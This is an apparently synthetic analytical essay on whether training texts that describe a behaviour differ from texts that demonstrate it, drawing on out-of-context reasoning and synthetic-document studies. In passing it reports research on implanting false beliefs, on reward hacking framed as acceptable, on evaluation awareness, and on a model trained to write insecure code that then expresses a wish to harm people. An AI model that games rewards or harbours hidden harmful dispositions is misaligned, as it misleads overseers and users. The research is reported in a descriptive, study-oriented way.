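# Descriptions and Demonstrations in Language Model Training: Is the Distinction Well Defined?

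## The two kinds of training text and how a model learns from both

To teach a language model a behaviour, researchers can train it on descriptions, which state a rule or a fact about the behaviour, or on demonstrations, in which the behaviour takes place. A company that wants its assistant to decline medical questions might train the model on articles explaining that the assistant declines them, or on sample conversations in which it does so. In both cases, however, the model is trained to predict the text piece by piece. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the distinction is real and, if so, what it consists of.

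### Working definitions and an example

Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, trained one chat model on both kinds of text at once. Their demonstrations were short exchanges in which the assistant refused to help with an ailing body part, such as an infected ear, and gave advice about a damaged object, such as a broken chair. Their descriptions were plain statements, outside any chat, about body parts and objects that did not appear in the exchanges. Some of these statements directed the assistant to answer questions about a particular body part, contrary to the pattern in the exchanges. Adding the statements multiplied the odds of the response they called for by about 1.8 (0.58 on a natural-log scale), a small but systematic effect. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, make nearly the same distinction under other names. They contrast instructions, which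 include rules and algorithms as well as commands, with examples of a procedure running on particular inputs.

A description is a training text that states a rule, fact or disposition governing a behaviour. A demonstration is a training text in which a particular instance of the behaviour takes place. The behaviour meant here is the test behaviour, which researchers measure after training and must choose before they classify any text. Both definitions are provisional, and even a very simple case raises problems for them.

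Let Zibble be an invented function that returns 2x + 3. (The name comes from one of the made-up Python functions of Cook and colleagues.) The test behaviour is giving the right output when a user asks for Zibble of some number. Here are five texts that might go into the training data:

- (a) "Zibble doubles its input and adds three."
- (b) `def Zibble(x): return 2*x + 3`
- (c) "Zibble(4) = 11"
- (d) a chat in which the user asks for Zibble of 4 and the assistant answers 11
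- (e) "To find Zibble of 4, double the 4 to get 8, because Zibble doubles its input, and then add three, which makes 11."

Texts (a) and (b) are descriptions because they specify the output for every number without computing any. Text (d) is an ordinary demonstration. Text (e) both states the rule and applies it, so it has parts of both kinds, which a researcher could separate.

Text (c), "Zibble(4) = 11", cannot be split into a description and a demonstration, because the same characters serve as both. It meets the definition of a description because it is a true statement about Zibble, as fit for an encyclopaedia as (a) is. It is also a demonstration, since it gives an instance of Zibble by pairing a particular input with its output. The equation carries less information than (a), since x + 7 and 3x − 1 also give 11 when x is 4, but the definition of a description does not require generality.

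### Tokens, loss and updates

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a computational system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and lower probabilities to other continuations. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A model such as Llama 3.1 405B has hundreds of billions of them.

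Training consists in adjusting the parameters so that the model predicts its training text better. The measure of error is the next-token loss:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁ ; θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together and wₜ for the token at position t. The sum runs over the scored tokens, the ones whose prediction error counts; developers can also mask a token, so that it serves only as context for later ones. Suppose, to keep the sum short, that "Zibble(4) = 11" consists of the three tokens "Zibble(4)", "=" and "11", and that an untrained model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.05. With natural logarithms the loss is

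−ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 − ln 0.05 = 2.30 + 0.69 + 3.00 = 5.99.

The three probabilities multiply to 0.0025, the probability the model gives the whole text, and −ln 0.0025 is again 5.99. Lowering the loss on a text therefore means raising its probability. If training raises the probability of "11" from 0.05 to 0.5, its term in the loss falls from 3.00 to 0.69. Jurafsky and Martin divide the sum by the number of tokens, which only rescales the loss for any one text.

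The formula scores every kind of text the same way, so text (a) goes through the same sum as text (d). The texts differ in the context they provide for each prediction. During training, the model predicts each token from the actual preceding text, not from its own earlier predictions. Text (a) does not contain "11". In (c), the model has to predict "11" from "Zibble(4) =" alone. In (d), it predicts the same number from a user's question, as it will have to in the test. In (e), the rule and the intermediate 8 appear before "11", which makes the prediction much easier.

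Cook and colleagues make the parallel explicit by defining a loss for each kind of text. Their declarative loss is −log p(s | c), where s is the wording of an instruction and c is a context that points to it, such as the name of a task. Their execution loss is −log p(y | c, x), where x is an input and y the solution. Both are next-token losses, but they differ in what the model predicts and what it conditions on.

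After computing the loss, the training program changes the parameters by a small step:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose. The training program moves each parameter the opposite way, by an amount scaled by the learning rate η, which Cook and colleagues set to 0.00001. The model uses the same parameters for every text, so a step taken for one text also changes its predictions on others. To a first approximation, a small step on text A changes the loss on text B by −η ∇L(A) · ∇L(B), so the step helps with B when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Whether training on "Zibble doubles its input and adds three" helps a model answer 11 in a chat therefore depends on the model's parameters as well as on the sentence.

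### The stages of training

Developers repeat this step many times, in stages that use different text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The first stage, pretraining, uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and academic papers. Midtraining then uses 100 billion tokens, with an emphasis on code, mathematics and general knowledge questions. A further stage trains the model to handle long inputs.

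*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually smaller than the phase before it and larger than the one after. The stage of training also doesn't determine the kind of text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and traces of step-by-step reasoning in their midtraining mix, so a model can learn from demonstrations well before anyone trains it as an assistant.

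A model that has only been pretrained tends to continue a request instead of carrying it out. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) cite an early GPT model that responded to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences" with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, corrects this by training the model on requests paired with suitable responses. These are now mostly in chat format, with turns for a user and an assistant. The model still learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining.

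The later stages work differently. In preference training, developers supply two responses to one prompt and train the model towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. In their reinforcement learning runs, Cook and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for a correct final answer in the proper format, 0 for a wrong one in the proper format and −1 for a missing or malformed one. Such runs need no ready-made text for the model to imitate. The distinction between describing and demonstrating therefore applies mainly to the stages before reinforcement learning, where someone has to decide what text to supply.

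### Out-of-context reasoning

Suppose a model has trained on text (a), and a user then asks it for Zibble of 7. The prompt contains the name and the number but not the rule. If the model answers 17 straight away, it has used something it learned only in training. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context window, the text in front of the model. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that replies "Camilo José Cela" without first writing down 1989 has presumably combined two facts internally.

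The reasoning may happen while the model computes its answer, or it may have happened earlier, when training stored the consequences of a fact in the parameters. Meinke and Evans raised both possibilities in 2023 and left the question of which is right to later work. A model can also infer a rule from instances. After training on many separate equations like (c), it may be able to state Zibble's rule in words, with no example in the prompt. Evans cautions that other definitions are in use, and that researchers often cannot be sure whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it. Invented functions help with the second problem, since no web page gives the value of Zibble at 7.

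Something like this has to happen for a description to change what a model does, and not just what it can recite. A demonstration such as (d) seems to need less, at least when the test question closely resembles the training one. But a model that has seen Zibble only at 4 still has to generalise to answer for 7.

### Synthetic documents

The main technique for training on descriptions at scale is synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that resemble pretraining text and convey some chosen content, then train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with several paragraphs describing a world in which a chosen fact is true. A language model uses this description to propose types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and then ideas for documents of each type. It then writes, critiques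 and revises the documents. The researchers add a tag, masked in the loss, to the start of each document and mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They fine-tune a model that is already an assistant on this mixture, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining. Without the tags and web pages, the trained model tends to mention the new fact in response to unrelated questions.

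Most of the facts in these experiments are false, so that the researchers can tell what a model learned from the documents. One set of documents gave the usual baking temperature for cakes as 450°F instead of 350°F, and one test was to write code for a smart oven. Slocum and colleagues found that models generally acted on the implanted facts in tasks like this one, although the tasks looked little like the documents. Training implanted claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text asserting it.

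Later pipelines follow the same plan. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one with 75 document types for each key fact, 40 ideas for each type and one to ten documents for each idea, or 3,000 to 30,000 documents per fact. The content has also moved beyond facts about the world. *Social Priors* (2026) lists two other kinds of implanted belief, one about the model's own situation, including how developers train and grade it, and the other about how AI systems behave. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests the second kind with about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) as compatible with good conduct. The paper reports that this did not protect the model from the broader misbehaviour that can follow from learning to reward-hack.

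The term "synthetic document" refers to a format. A made-up news story, for example, can recount an assistant declining a medical question, so it contains an instance of the behaviour as well as any statements about it. Training on synthetic documents is therefore different from training on descriptions, though researchers often do both at once.

### Why developers need the distinction

Developers cannot show a model all the conduct they want, so they have to choose between describing it and showing it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, give this limit as the reason for alignment midtraining, in which a model trains on documents about the facts, rules or motives that should guide it before it learns from chats. Developers hope that a stated principle will guide the model in situations that no sample conversation covers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues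 (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, partly support this hope. They judge from Anthropic's work with its Claude models, which included training on documents about the constitution that sets out the models' intended character, that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone and that combining the two works best. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining was less effective when a behaviour was only described, with no direct examples in the documents or the later fine-tuning.

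A developer deciding how to spend a training budget would want to know which finding to act on, and both depend on being able to tell descriptions from demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues contrast their synthetic documents with demonstration data, yet those documents include stories in which an AI behaves admirably, and by the working definition such a story can be a demonstration. If a corpus of supposed descriptions contains many of these stories, its success may be due to the stories, the stated principles or the document format, and a comparison with chat data will not show which.

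## The case for two distinct kinds of text, and the criteria used to separate them

"Zibble(4) = 11" counts as both a description and a demonstration because the working definitions do not require a description to be general. Someone who believes the two kinds of text are distinct can add that requirement. A description would then state a rule that covers an open-ended range of cases, and a demonstration would present a single case, so the equation would count only as a demonstration.

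### Rules and instances

The argument for drawing the line here is that the two kinds of text leave a model different amounts to work out. "Zibble doubles its input and adds three" covers every number but contains no outputs. To answer 17 when a user asks for zibble(7), a model has to connect the name in the question with this sentence, double 7, add three, and reply in a form the user expects. "Zibble(4) = 11" requires no such work for 4, but it doesn't determine the rule. The rules 2x + 3, x + 7 and x² − 5 all return 11 at 4, but at 7 they return 17, 14 and 44.

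Further demonstrations narrow the choice of rule without settling it. Every function of the form

2x + 3 + (x − 4)g(x)

returns 11 at 4, whatever g is, because the last term is zero there. Setting g(x) = −1 gives x + 7, and setting g(x) = x + 2 gives x² − 5. The demonstration "Zibble(7) = 17" rules out both of these but still allows every function of the form 2x + 3 + (x − 4)(x − 7)h(x). If h(x) = 1, Zibble of 10 is 41 and not 23. Any finite list of demonstrations leaves a gap of this sort, which a one-sentence description closes.

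An example of conduct can also fit more than one rule. A chatbot that answers a question about the weather with "Es ist sonnig" may answer everything in German, or only questions about the weather. The sentence "This chatbot answers in German" settles which, but it also needs interpreting, for example when a user asks for a translation into French.

One objection is that models do not treat all the rules compatible with a set of demonstrations as equally likely. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on input-output pairs from an unknown function. For simple functions such as x + 14 and 3x + 2, the model could then write the function in Python, invert it and combine it with other functions. Demonstrations can therefore convey a rule in practice, at least when the rule is simple and there are enough demonstrations. But the model reaches the rule by induction, so it could reproduce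 every training pair and still settle on the wrong rule. Going from a rule to a case is deduction, and there the model may know the rule but fail to apply it.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, distinguish the two kinds of text by treating a fictional chatbot's characteristic outputs as a set. A description states properties of the outputs in the set, while a demonstration is one of those outputs. Membership ranges from 0 to 1. One of their chatbots, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels, so a reply in which 90% of the words do so has a higher degree of membership than a reply with 40%. The sentence "Axolotl prefers words that begin with vowels" describes the set but is a poor member of it, since only one of its seven words begins with a vowel.

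This account makes the distinction precise, but the two kinds can overlap, because a text can describe a class and also belong to it. For example, "Dieser Chatbot antwortet auf Deutsch" means "This chatbot answers in German" and is itself in German.

### Behaviour learned from descriptions alone

If the argument is right, a model trained only on descriptions needs a further step to act on them. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could take that step. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) credits Berglund, Stickland and colleagues with introducing out-of-context reasoning as a subject of study. They invented seven chatbots and gave each a task. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. Kakapo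 extracts a name from the input, Narwhal labels the input's sentiment, and Quokka always replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The training data described these tasks without showing any of them. In the test, the model received a chatbot's name and an input, and had to produce that chatbot's reply.

Berglund and colleagues' first attempt failed. They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot. The model scored at most 6%, against 2% without the fine-tuning, and they attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. They then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. They had checked by hand that none of the paraphrases contained an example of the task.

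It reached about 37% with added demonstrations from three other chatbots that were not part of the test. Each demonstration included a line of reasoning in which the chatbot recalled its description, for instance that as Oryx it had to respond in French, followed by a reply that matched the description. The model could learn from these demonstrations how to act on a description. Without paraphrases, however, the same demonstrations gave no improvement over the untrained model.

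Scores varied widely between tasks. In the version with added demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model scored 100% on imitating the Quokka chatbot, 70% on opposites and 60% on calling codes, but only 10% on sentiment and on names. It scored zero on answering in German and on answering incorrectly. Quokka is a doubtful case of acting on a description, because its description contains the sentence the model has to produce. The average over the other six tasks is about 25%. A perfect Quokka score adds 14 points to the seven-task average, so Quokka may account for most of the 17% that the model achieved from descriptions alone.

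A harder version split the information between two kinds of document. One stated that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and the other stated what Pangolin does. The prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model scored 9%. Yet with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German to most of the inputs that called for it, so the description may have affected the models even though the score for German in the easier version was zero.

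Berglund and colleagues also tested whether models could recall the descriptions in response to new prompts. Even the smallest models learned to do this about as well as possible, but they remained poor at acting on the descriptions. This is good evidence that the two kinds of text are distinct, because training on demonstrations of a behaviour would not leave a model able to state the rule but unable to follow it.

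A description can also affect what a model learns later. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained two sets of LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters, leaving the descriptions of Pangolin out of the data for one set. They then used reinforcement learning on English requests for Pangolin's view of a film. The reward was up to 1 for a positive tone and a further 10 for replying in German. After 500 training steps, the models that had seen the descriptions used German in 88% of replies, while the others never found the larger reward. The descriptions had made German replies just common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen them, even though a model of this size had answered as Pangolin in German only 9% of the time in the main test.

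The paper acknowledges that GPT-3 could already write German and give opposites after pretraining, so the descriptions only had to link a skill it already had to a new name. Berglund and colleagues suggested that tasks with no examples in pretraining would be a stronger test. Cook and colleagues have since had some success with invented functions and ciphers.

Later work also tested the reverse inference, from behaviour to name. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o on descriptions of Pangolin, Albatross and Axolotl, showed it replies typical of one of them, and asked the model its name. After at least one reply in German, it called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it had seen no replies. It could not reliably identify the other two chatbots from their replies. However, the descriptions did help it learn Axolotl's habit of using words that begin with vowels from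 demonstrations. After four rounds of training on replies with a rising share of these words, they made up half the words in its own replies. A model that had not seen the descriptions needed seven rounds. The descriptions did not help the smaller GPT-4o mini learn the habit faster.

Evans, who co-authored the chatbot experiments, notes in his 2026 primer that the 2023 papers studied weaker models. Their percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Slocum and colleagues, for instance, found that models trained on large sets of varied documents generally acted on the facts in them. The finding that training documents need to be varied has held up better than the low scores.

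### Four ways to draw the line

Researchers who report such results differ in what they mean by a description. They use at least four criteria to distinguish descriptions from demonstrations, and the two datasets being compared often differ on several of these at once.

In the argument about rules and instances, the criterion is how general a text's content is. Imran and colleagues use this criterion when they contrast "abstract descriptions" with "example instances or demonstrations". Cook and colleagues come close to it when they describe declarative data as texts that "specify behaviours without showing how to execute them".

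The words "declarative" and "procedural" are not a reliable guide to this criterion, because they originally described what a person knows. Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, trace them to theories of human cognition and to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. A cyclist may be unable to explain how to ride, and someone who has memorised a manual may still be unable to do it. Berglund and colleagues keep this sense when they describe their test as a move from declarative information to procedural knowledge.

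When applied to texts, "declarative" can refer to specific facts and "procedural" to general statements, which reverses their usual match with descriptions and demonstrations. Li and colleagues define declarative knowledge as independent facts needed to answer a question, and procedural knowledge as "a generalized strategy" free of such facts. They used GPT-4 to split the reasoning behind each answer into these two parts and gave one or both to models as hints. The declarative hints helped more on most of 13 datasets. This is not evidence that descriptions work better than demonstrations, because the hints were in the prompt rather than the training data, and the procedural hints were the general ones. Because the order of the facts could reveal the procedure, Li and colleagues also shuffled them and mixed in irrelevant ones.

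Researchers have placed source code on both sides of the distinction. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced two models' answers. The answers to factual questions often appeared in the 500 most influential documents (in 55% of cases for the smaller model). The answers to mathematical questions almost never did, and the influential documents for those questions often contained a method in the form of code or formulae. Ruis and colleagues call this procedural knowledge, whether a document describes the method in general or applies it to particular numbers. Cook and colleagues, who include Ruis, classify source code as declarative. The two classifications don't contradict each other, because the first paper separates methods from stored answers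 and the second separates specifications from executions.

Format is much easier to check. Baines and colleagues state that their midtraining documents "do not use user/assistant formatting", and Kutasov and colleagues write that theirs "resembled generic pre-training documents, rather than demonstration data". A simple program could sort texts by format, but the resulting groups may have little to do with content. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that their standard corpus includes many explicit demonstrations. Conversely, texts in a chat format can keep their general content. Imran and colleagues stored their descriptions as questions from a user and answers from an assistant, and Kutasov and colleagues, in one comparison, turned documents about Claude's constitution into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values.

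A text's place in the training record is easy to confuse with its format. Many fine-tuning datasets consist of records with two fields, a prompt and a completion. Meinke and Evans put each description in the completion field and left the prompt empty, whereas each demonstration answered a prompt. In their experiment on teacher profiles, each profile followed a prompt such as "Teacher from Spain:", while each statement about a country's teachers had no prompt. Neither kind of text was a chat, so the two datasets differed in place but not in format. Place would not have separated descriptions from demonstrations in the GPT-3 experiments of Berglund and colleagues, who put every document, including demonstrations, in the completion field.

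The remaining criterion is whether a text has the form of the output that researchers will measure. This criterion explains why Berglund and colleagues call some descriptions demonstrations in *Taken out of context*. One experiment covered 60 chatbots, each with two conflicting descriptions attributed to invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained a description with no source attached, which agreed with one of the two. These unattributed descriptions are the ones the paper calls demonstrations. The test required the model to state the tasks of the other 20 chatbots, so it had to produce the same kind of sentence as an unattributed description. When the demonstrations agreed with TechNews 75% of the time, the model followed TechNews on 92% of the test chatbots.

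A text can also resemble the test in only some respects. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a language model wrote several documents for each question in an evaluation, showing an AI in a similar scenario and the action it took. The documents totaled about a billion tokens and cost roughly $500 to produce. They match the test in situation and conduct but not in layout.

### Hard cases

The table applies the four criteria to five texts. It lists a test behaviour for each text, because a text's relation to the test is undefined without one.

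| Text | Test behaviour | Generality | Format | Place | Relation to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code for Zibble, standing alone | Giving Zibble's output for a number | Description | Description | Description | Description |
| A textbook's worked problem | Solving a similar problem | Demonstration | Description | Description | Demonstration |
| A story about an honest AI | Answering users honestly | Demonstration | Description | Description | Demonstration where the AI speaks, description elsewhere |
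| An assistant telling a user "I value honesty" | Telling a user an unwelcome truth | Description | Demonstration | Demonstration | Description |
| An article quoting a chat in which an assistant declines a medical question | Declining medical questions | Demonstration | Unclear: a chat inside a document | Description | Demonstration |

Only the source code gets the same label under every criterion, and a change of context can break that agreement. If the code follows the statement of a programming problem, as solutions do on a site for coding exercises, it becomes the answer to a prompt. If the test is to write such code, the code also has the same form as the tested output. It would then be a demonstration by its place and by its relation to the test, even though the code itself is unchanged.

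The worked problem and the remark about honesty receive opposite labels on every criterion. If a study trained one model on textbook problems and another on assistants' statements of their values, it could report from the same scores that descriptions worked better than demonstrations, or the reverse, because the textbook problems count as descriptions when classified by format but as demonstrations when classified by generality.

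The story raises a difficulty for the criterion of generality. "The ship's computer told the captain the truth" reports an honest act, but it contains no words that an assistant could say to a user. A line of dialogue in which the computer admits its mistake does contain such words. Generality classifies both as demonstrations because each concerns a single case. Only the relation to the test separates an act that is merely reported from one shown in the character's own words. A corpus of stories like the one Kutasov and colleagues used could contain many acts of one kind and few of the other.

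How to classify the quoted chat depends largely on where the text begins and ends. If a researcher deletes the rest of the article and restores the markers for the user's and assistant's turns, the same exchange becomes an ordinary chat demonstration.

### Vagueness and ambiguity

Some of these difficulties come from vagueness. "Zibble of 2, 4, 6 and 8 is 7, 11, 15 and 19" and "for even numbers from 2 to 8, Zibble doubles the input and adds three" cover the same four cases, and there is no definite number of cases at which a list becomes a rule. Vagueness of this kind does not refute the distinction, because clear cases remain. The plain sentence about Zibble is a description by all four criteria, and the chat in which an assistant answers 11 is a demonstration by all four.

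The worked problem clearly concerns a single case and is not a chat, so it isn't borderline. Its labels conflict because the criteria pick out different properties, and researchers use the same pair of words for all of them. This ambiguity is a more serious problem than vagueness for a claim such as "descriptions generalise better than demonstrations", which could be true of documents and chats but false of rules and instances. An experiment that compares explanatory articles with sample chats cannot show which distinction the claim holds for, because it changes all four properties together.

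Descriptions and demonstrations can still be distinguished by their content. Generality is the strongest criterion, because the argument about rules and instances supports it and changing a text's layout doesn't affect it. A researcher can change the format or place of a text without changing its content, and a text's relation to the test depends on the test. But generality may explain only a small part of what training on a text does. The descriptions of Quokka and Pangolin are equally general, since both cover every possible input. After training on both, the largest GPT-3 model scored 100% as Quokka and 0% as Pangolin in the same test. The obvious difference is that Quokka's description contained the words of the reply.

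## The case that every document is a demonstration of writing that document

A model that learns to reproduce Quokka's description also learns to write Quokka's reply. Pangolin's description is an English sentence about German, so a model that learns to reproduce it learns to write English. This explanation of the two scores treats each description as a sample of writing. Any training text can be treated this way, which leads to the view that there is only one kind of text and every document is a demonstration of writing that document.

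### From the chain rule to single predictions

The argument starts from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a whole text is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each token:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The rule holds for every sequence of tokens, whatever the sequence means. If each word counts as a token, training on "Zibble doubles its input and adds three" involves seven predictions. The model has to predict "Zibble" at the start, "doubles" after "Zibble", and so on up to "three" after "Zibble doubles its input and adds". Each pair of a prefix (the text so far) and the token that came next is an example of what to write after that prefix, just as a sample chat is an example of what to write after a user's question.

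*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, splits the sentence "The answer is a question" into pairs, each made of a context and the word that follows it. The word "answer" is the next word in the first pair and part of the context in the second, so whether a word is a question or an answer depends on the pair.

The training loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in the text, not on whether the text is true. Suppose nine in ten documents containing the words "Zibble doubles its input and adds" continue with "three", and one in ten with "four". The loss is lowest when the model gives "three" a probability of 0.9 and "four" a probability of 0.1, even if "four" is correct. *Simulators* describes training as bringing predictions closer to the training examples "independent of truth".

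The loss also doesn't measure whether a model follows the instructions in a document. Training on the sentence "Never write the word twelve" makes a model more likely to write "twelve" after "Never write the word". A model could also predict every word of "Zibble doubles its input and adds three" with near certainty, giving a loss close to zero, and still answer 12 instead of 11 when a user asks for Zibble of 4. Training on the sentence directly rewards writing the sentence, and any change in the model's answer is a side effect.

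| Training text | Prefix | Next token | What the pair demonstrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement of Zibble's rule | "Zibble doubles its input and adds" | "three" | Finishing a statement of the rule |
| An equation | "Zibble(4) =" | "11" | Completing an equation |
| A chat | A user's request for Zibble of 4 | "11" | Answering a user |
| A prohibition | "Never write the word" | "twelve" | Finishing a prohibition |

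### Pretraining as imitation learning

Researchers who train robots and self-driving cars already have a theory of learning from such pairs. In imitation learning, a learner receives records of what an expert did in various situations and learns to act as the expert would. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's action from the situation, such as the steering angle from a view of the road.

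Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and taking the action only adds that token to the text. The "expert" is whatever process produced the training documents. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) applies the same view to pretraining. This view is now common enough to be taught, and a conference tutorial by Block, Foster and Simchowitz (2025), *Foundations of Imitation Learning*, covered both language modelling and continuous control.

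Descriptions are harder to distinguish from demonstrations for language models than for programs that learn to drive. A behaviour cloning program can learn nothing from a driving manual, because the manual contains no steering commands. It needs recordings of someone driving, so descriptions and demonstrations of driving are different types of data. But a language model acts by writing, and manuals and transcripts are both pieces of writing.

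Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, contrasts this with how people learn. During pretraining, an observation that the next letter is "a" becomes the behaviour of producing "a" in that context. In people, observing a behaviour doesn't directly lead to doing it. Someone who sees an admired friend take up skateboarding may copy them, but may be put off if the skateboarder is someone they despise. A person can also read that Pangolin answers in German without becoming more inclined to write that sentence, whereas a language model trained on the sentence becomes more likely to write it.

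Byrnes adds that a model may not generalise as a person would, and that much training text is fiction or data dumps, which differ from ordinary human behaviour. It is hard to say who the expert author of a server log is, but the formal argument doesn't need a human expert. In a later post, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes (2026) also counts training on another model's solutions as imitative learning.

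The theory of imitation also specifies what copying can guarantee. Rohatgi and colleagues restate a result for the case where one of the candidate models exactly matches the process that wrote the documents. Let K be the number of candidates, M the number of independent documents, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. Someone who picks the candidate with the lowest next-token loss gets a model whose average score falls short of the original writers' by at most

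√(2 ln(K/δ) / M)

on any measure of quality that runs from 0 to 1. With a million candidates, 10,000 documents and a 1% chance of failure, the shortfall is at most about 0.06. The measure can be coherence, correctness or anything else about the text, but the guarantee covers only prompts drawn in the same way as those in training. For 10,000 articles about Zibble, it promises new articles about as good as the originals. It promises nothing about a chat in which a user asks for Zibble of 7.

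When no candidate model matches the writers exactly, small errors can build up over a long text, much as a car trained on recordings of driving can drift off the road. This can happen with both articles and chats, so it doesn't separate descriptions from demonstrations.

### Documents as evidence about their authors

A model that imitates documents well may have to learn something about the people who wrote them. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a text that begins with evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model needs to predict what else someone who believes this would say.

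Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopaedia. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article consisted of ten propositions from a single author, with no label for the author's type. After training on 10,000 articles, a small neural network produced articles that mostly kept to one author's beliefs. Of its articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the rest only with an O-type author. A simple classifier predicted the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy.

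That may be about as accurate as anyone could be. If the two sets of propositions are equally large and don't overlap, an O-type author will write five propositions in a row from the same set one time in sixteen. An ideal reader would misjudge only those articles. Since a third of the authors are O-type, that reader would be right 98% of the time after five propositions. Andreas also set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, and it then produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

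Real documents are much messier, and Andreas warns that language models only approximate this picture. Andreas's survey includes a study that used TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer online is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a GPT-3-era model answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories.

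On this account, a document demonstrates how a particular kind of author writes. An author who writes "Zibble doubles its input and adds three" would presumably also write "Zibble(7) = 17", so a model that learned to imitate the author, and not just the sentence, might answer 17 when asked for Zibble(7).

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply a similar idea to chat assistants. They propose that training on a response y to an input x makes the assistant more like a character who would say y in response to x. Their main example is a model that learns to put security flaws in code and then expresses a wish to harm people. This broader misbehaviour does not appear when the user asks for insecure code in each training example. The code is essentially the same, but the request changes what it implies about the character. Marks and colleagues also count declarative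 statements about the assistant as evidence of its character, and use this to explain why a model trained only on descriptions of Pangolin can answer in German.

None of these works states that every document is a demonstration of writing that document. The thesis is a reconstruction from the formal equivalence with behaviour cloning and the idea that documents reveal their authors. *Simulators* comes closest. It states that "GPT is behavior cloning", but adds that the thing cloned is a universe and not a single demonstrator, and that many predictions, such as the year in a timestamp, do not correspond to the action of anyone pursuing a goal. Marks and colleagues keep the usual contrast between descriptions and demonstrations, stressing that the Pangolin model had no demonstrations of German replies. Cook and colleagues contradict the thesis in their wording, writing that much pretraining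 data "does not consist of demonstrations", although they define both of their losses as next-token losses.

### Demonstration as a relation

If all documents are demonstrations, the word "demonstration" cannot separate some documents from others. The claim that "descriptions generalise better than demonstrations" then has no two groups to compare, and the theory cannot help a developer choose between explanatory articles and sample chats. The chain rule applies equally to a poem, a tax form and a list of random numbers, so it does not distinguish the sentence about Zibble from any other text.

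A defender of the thesis can reply that demonstration is a relation between a text and a behaviour. Every text demonstrates some behaviour, so the useful question is whether it demonstrates the behaviour being tested. "Zibble doubles its input and adds three" demonstrates stating Zibble's rule. It therefore demonstrates the tested behaviour if the test asks a model to state the rule, but not if the test asks for Zibble of 7.

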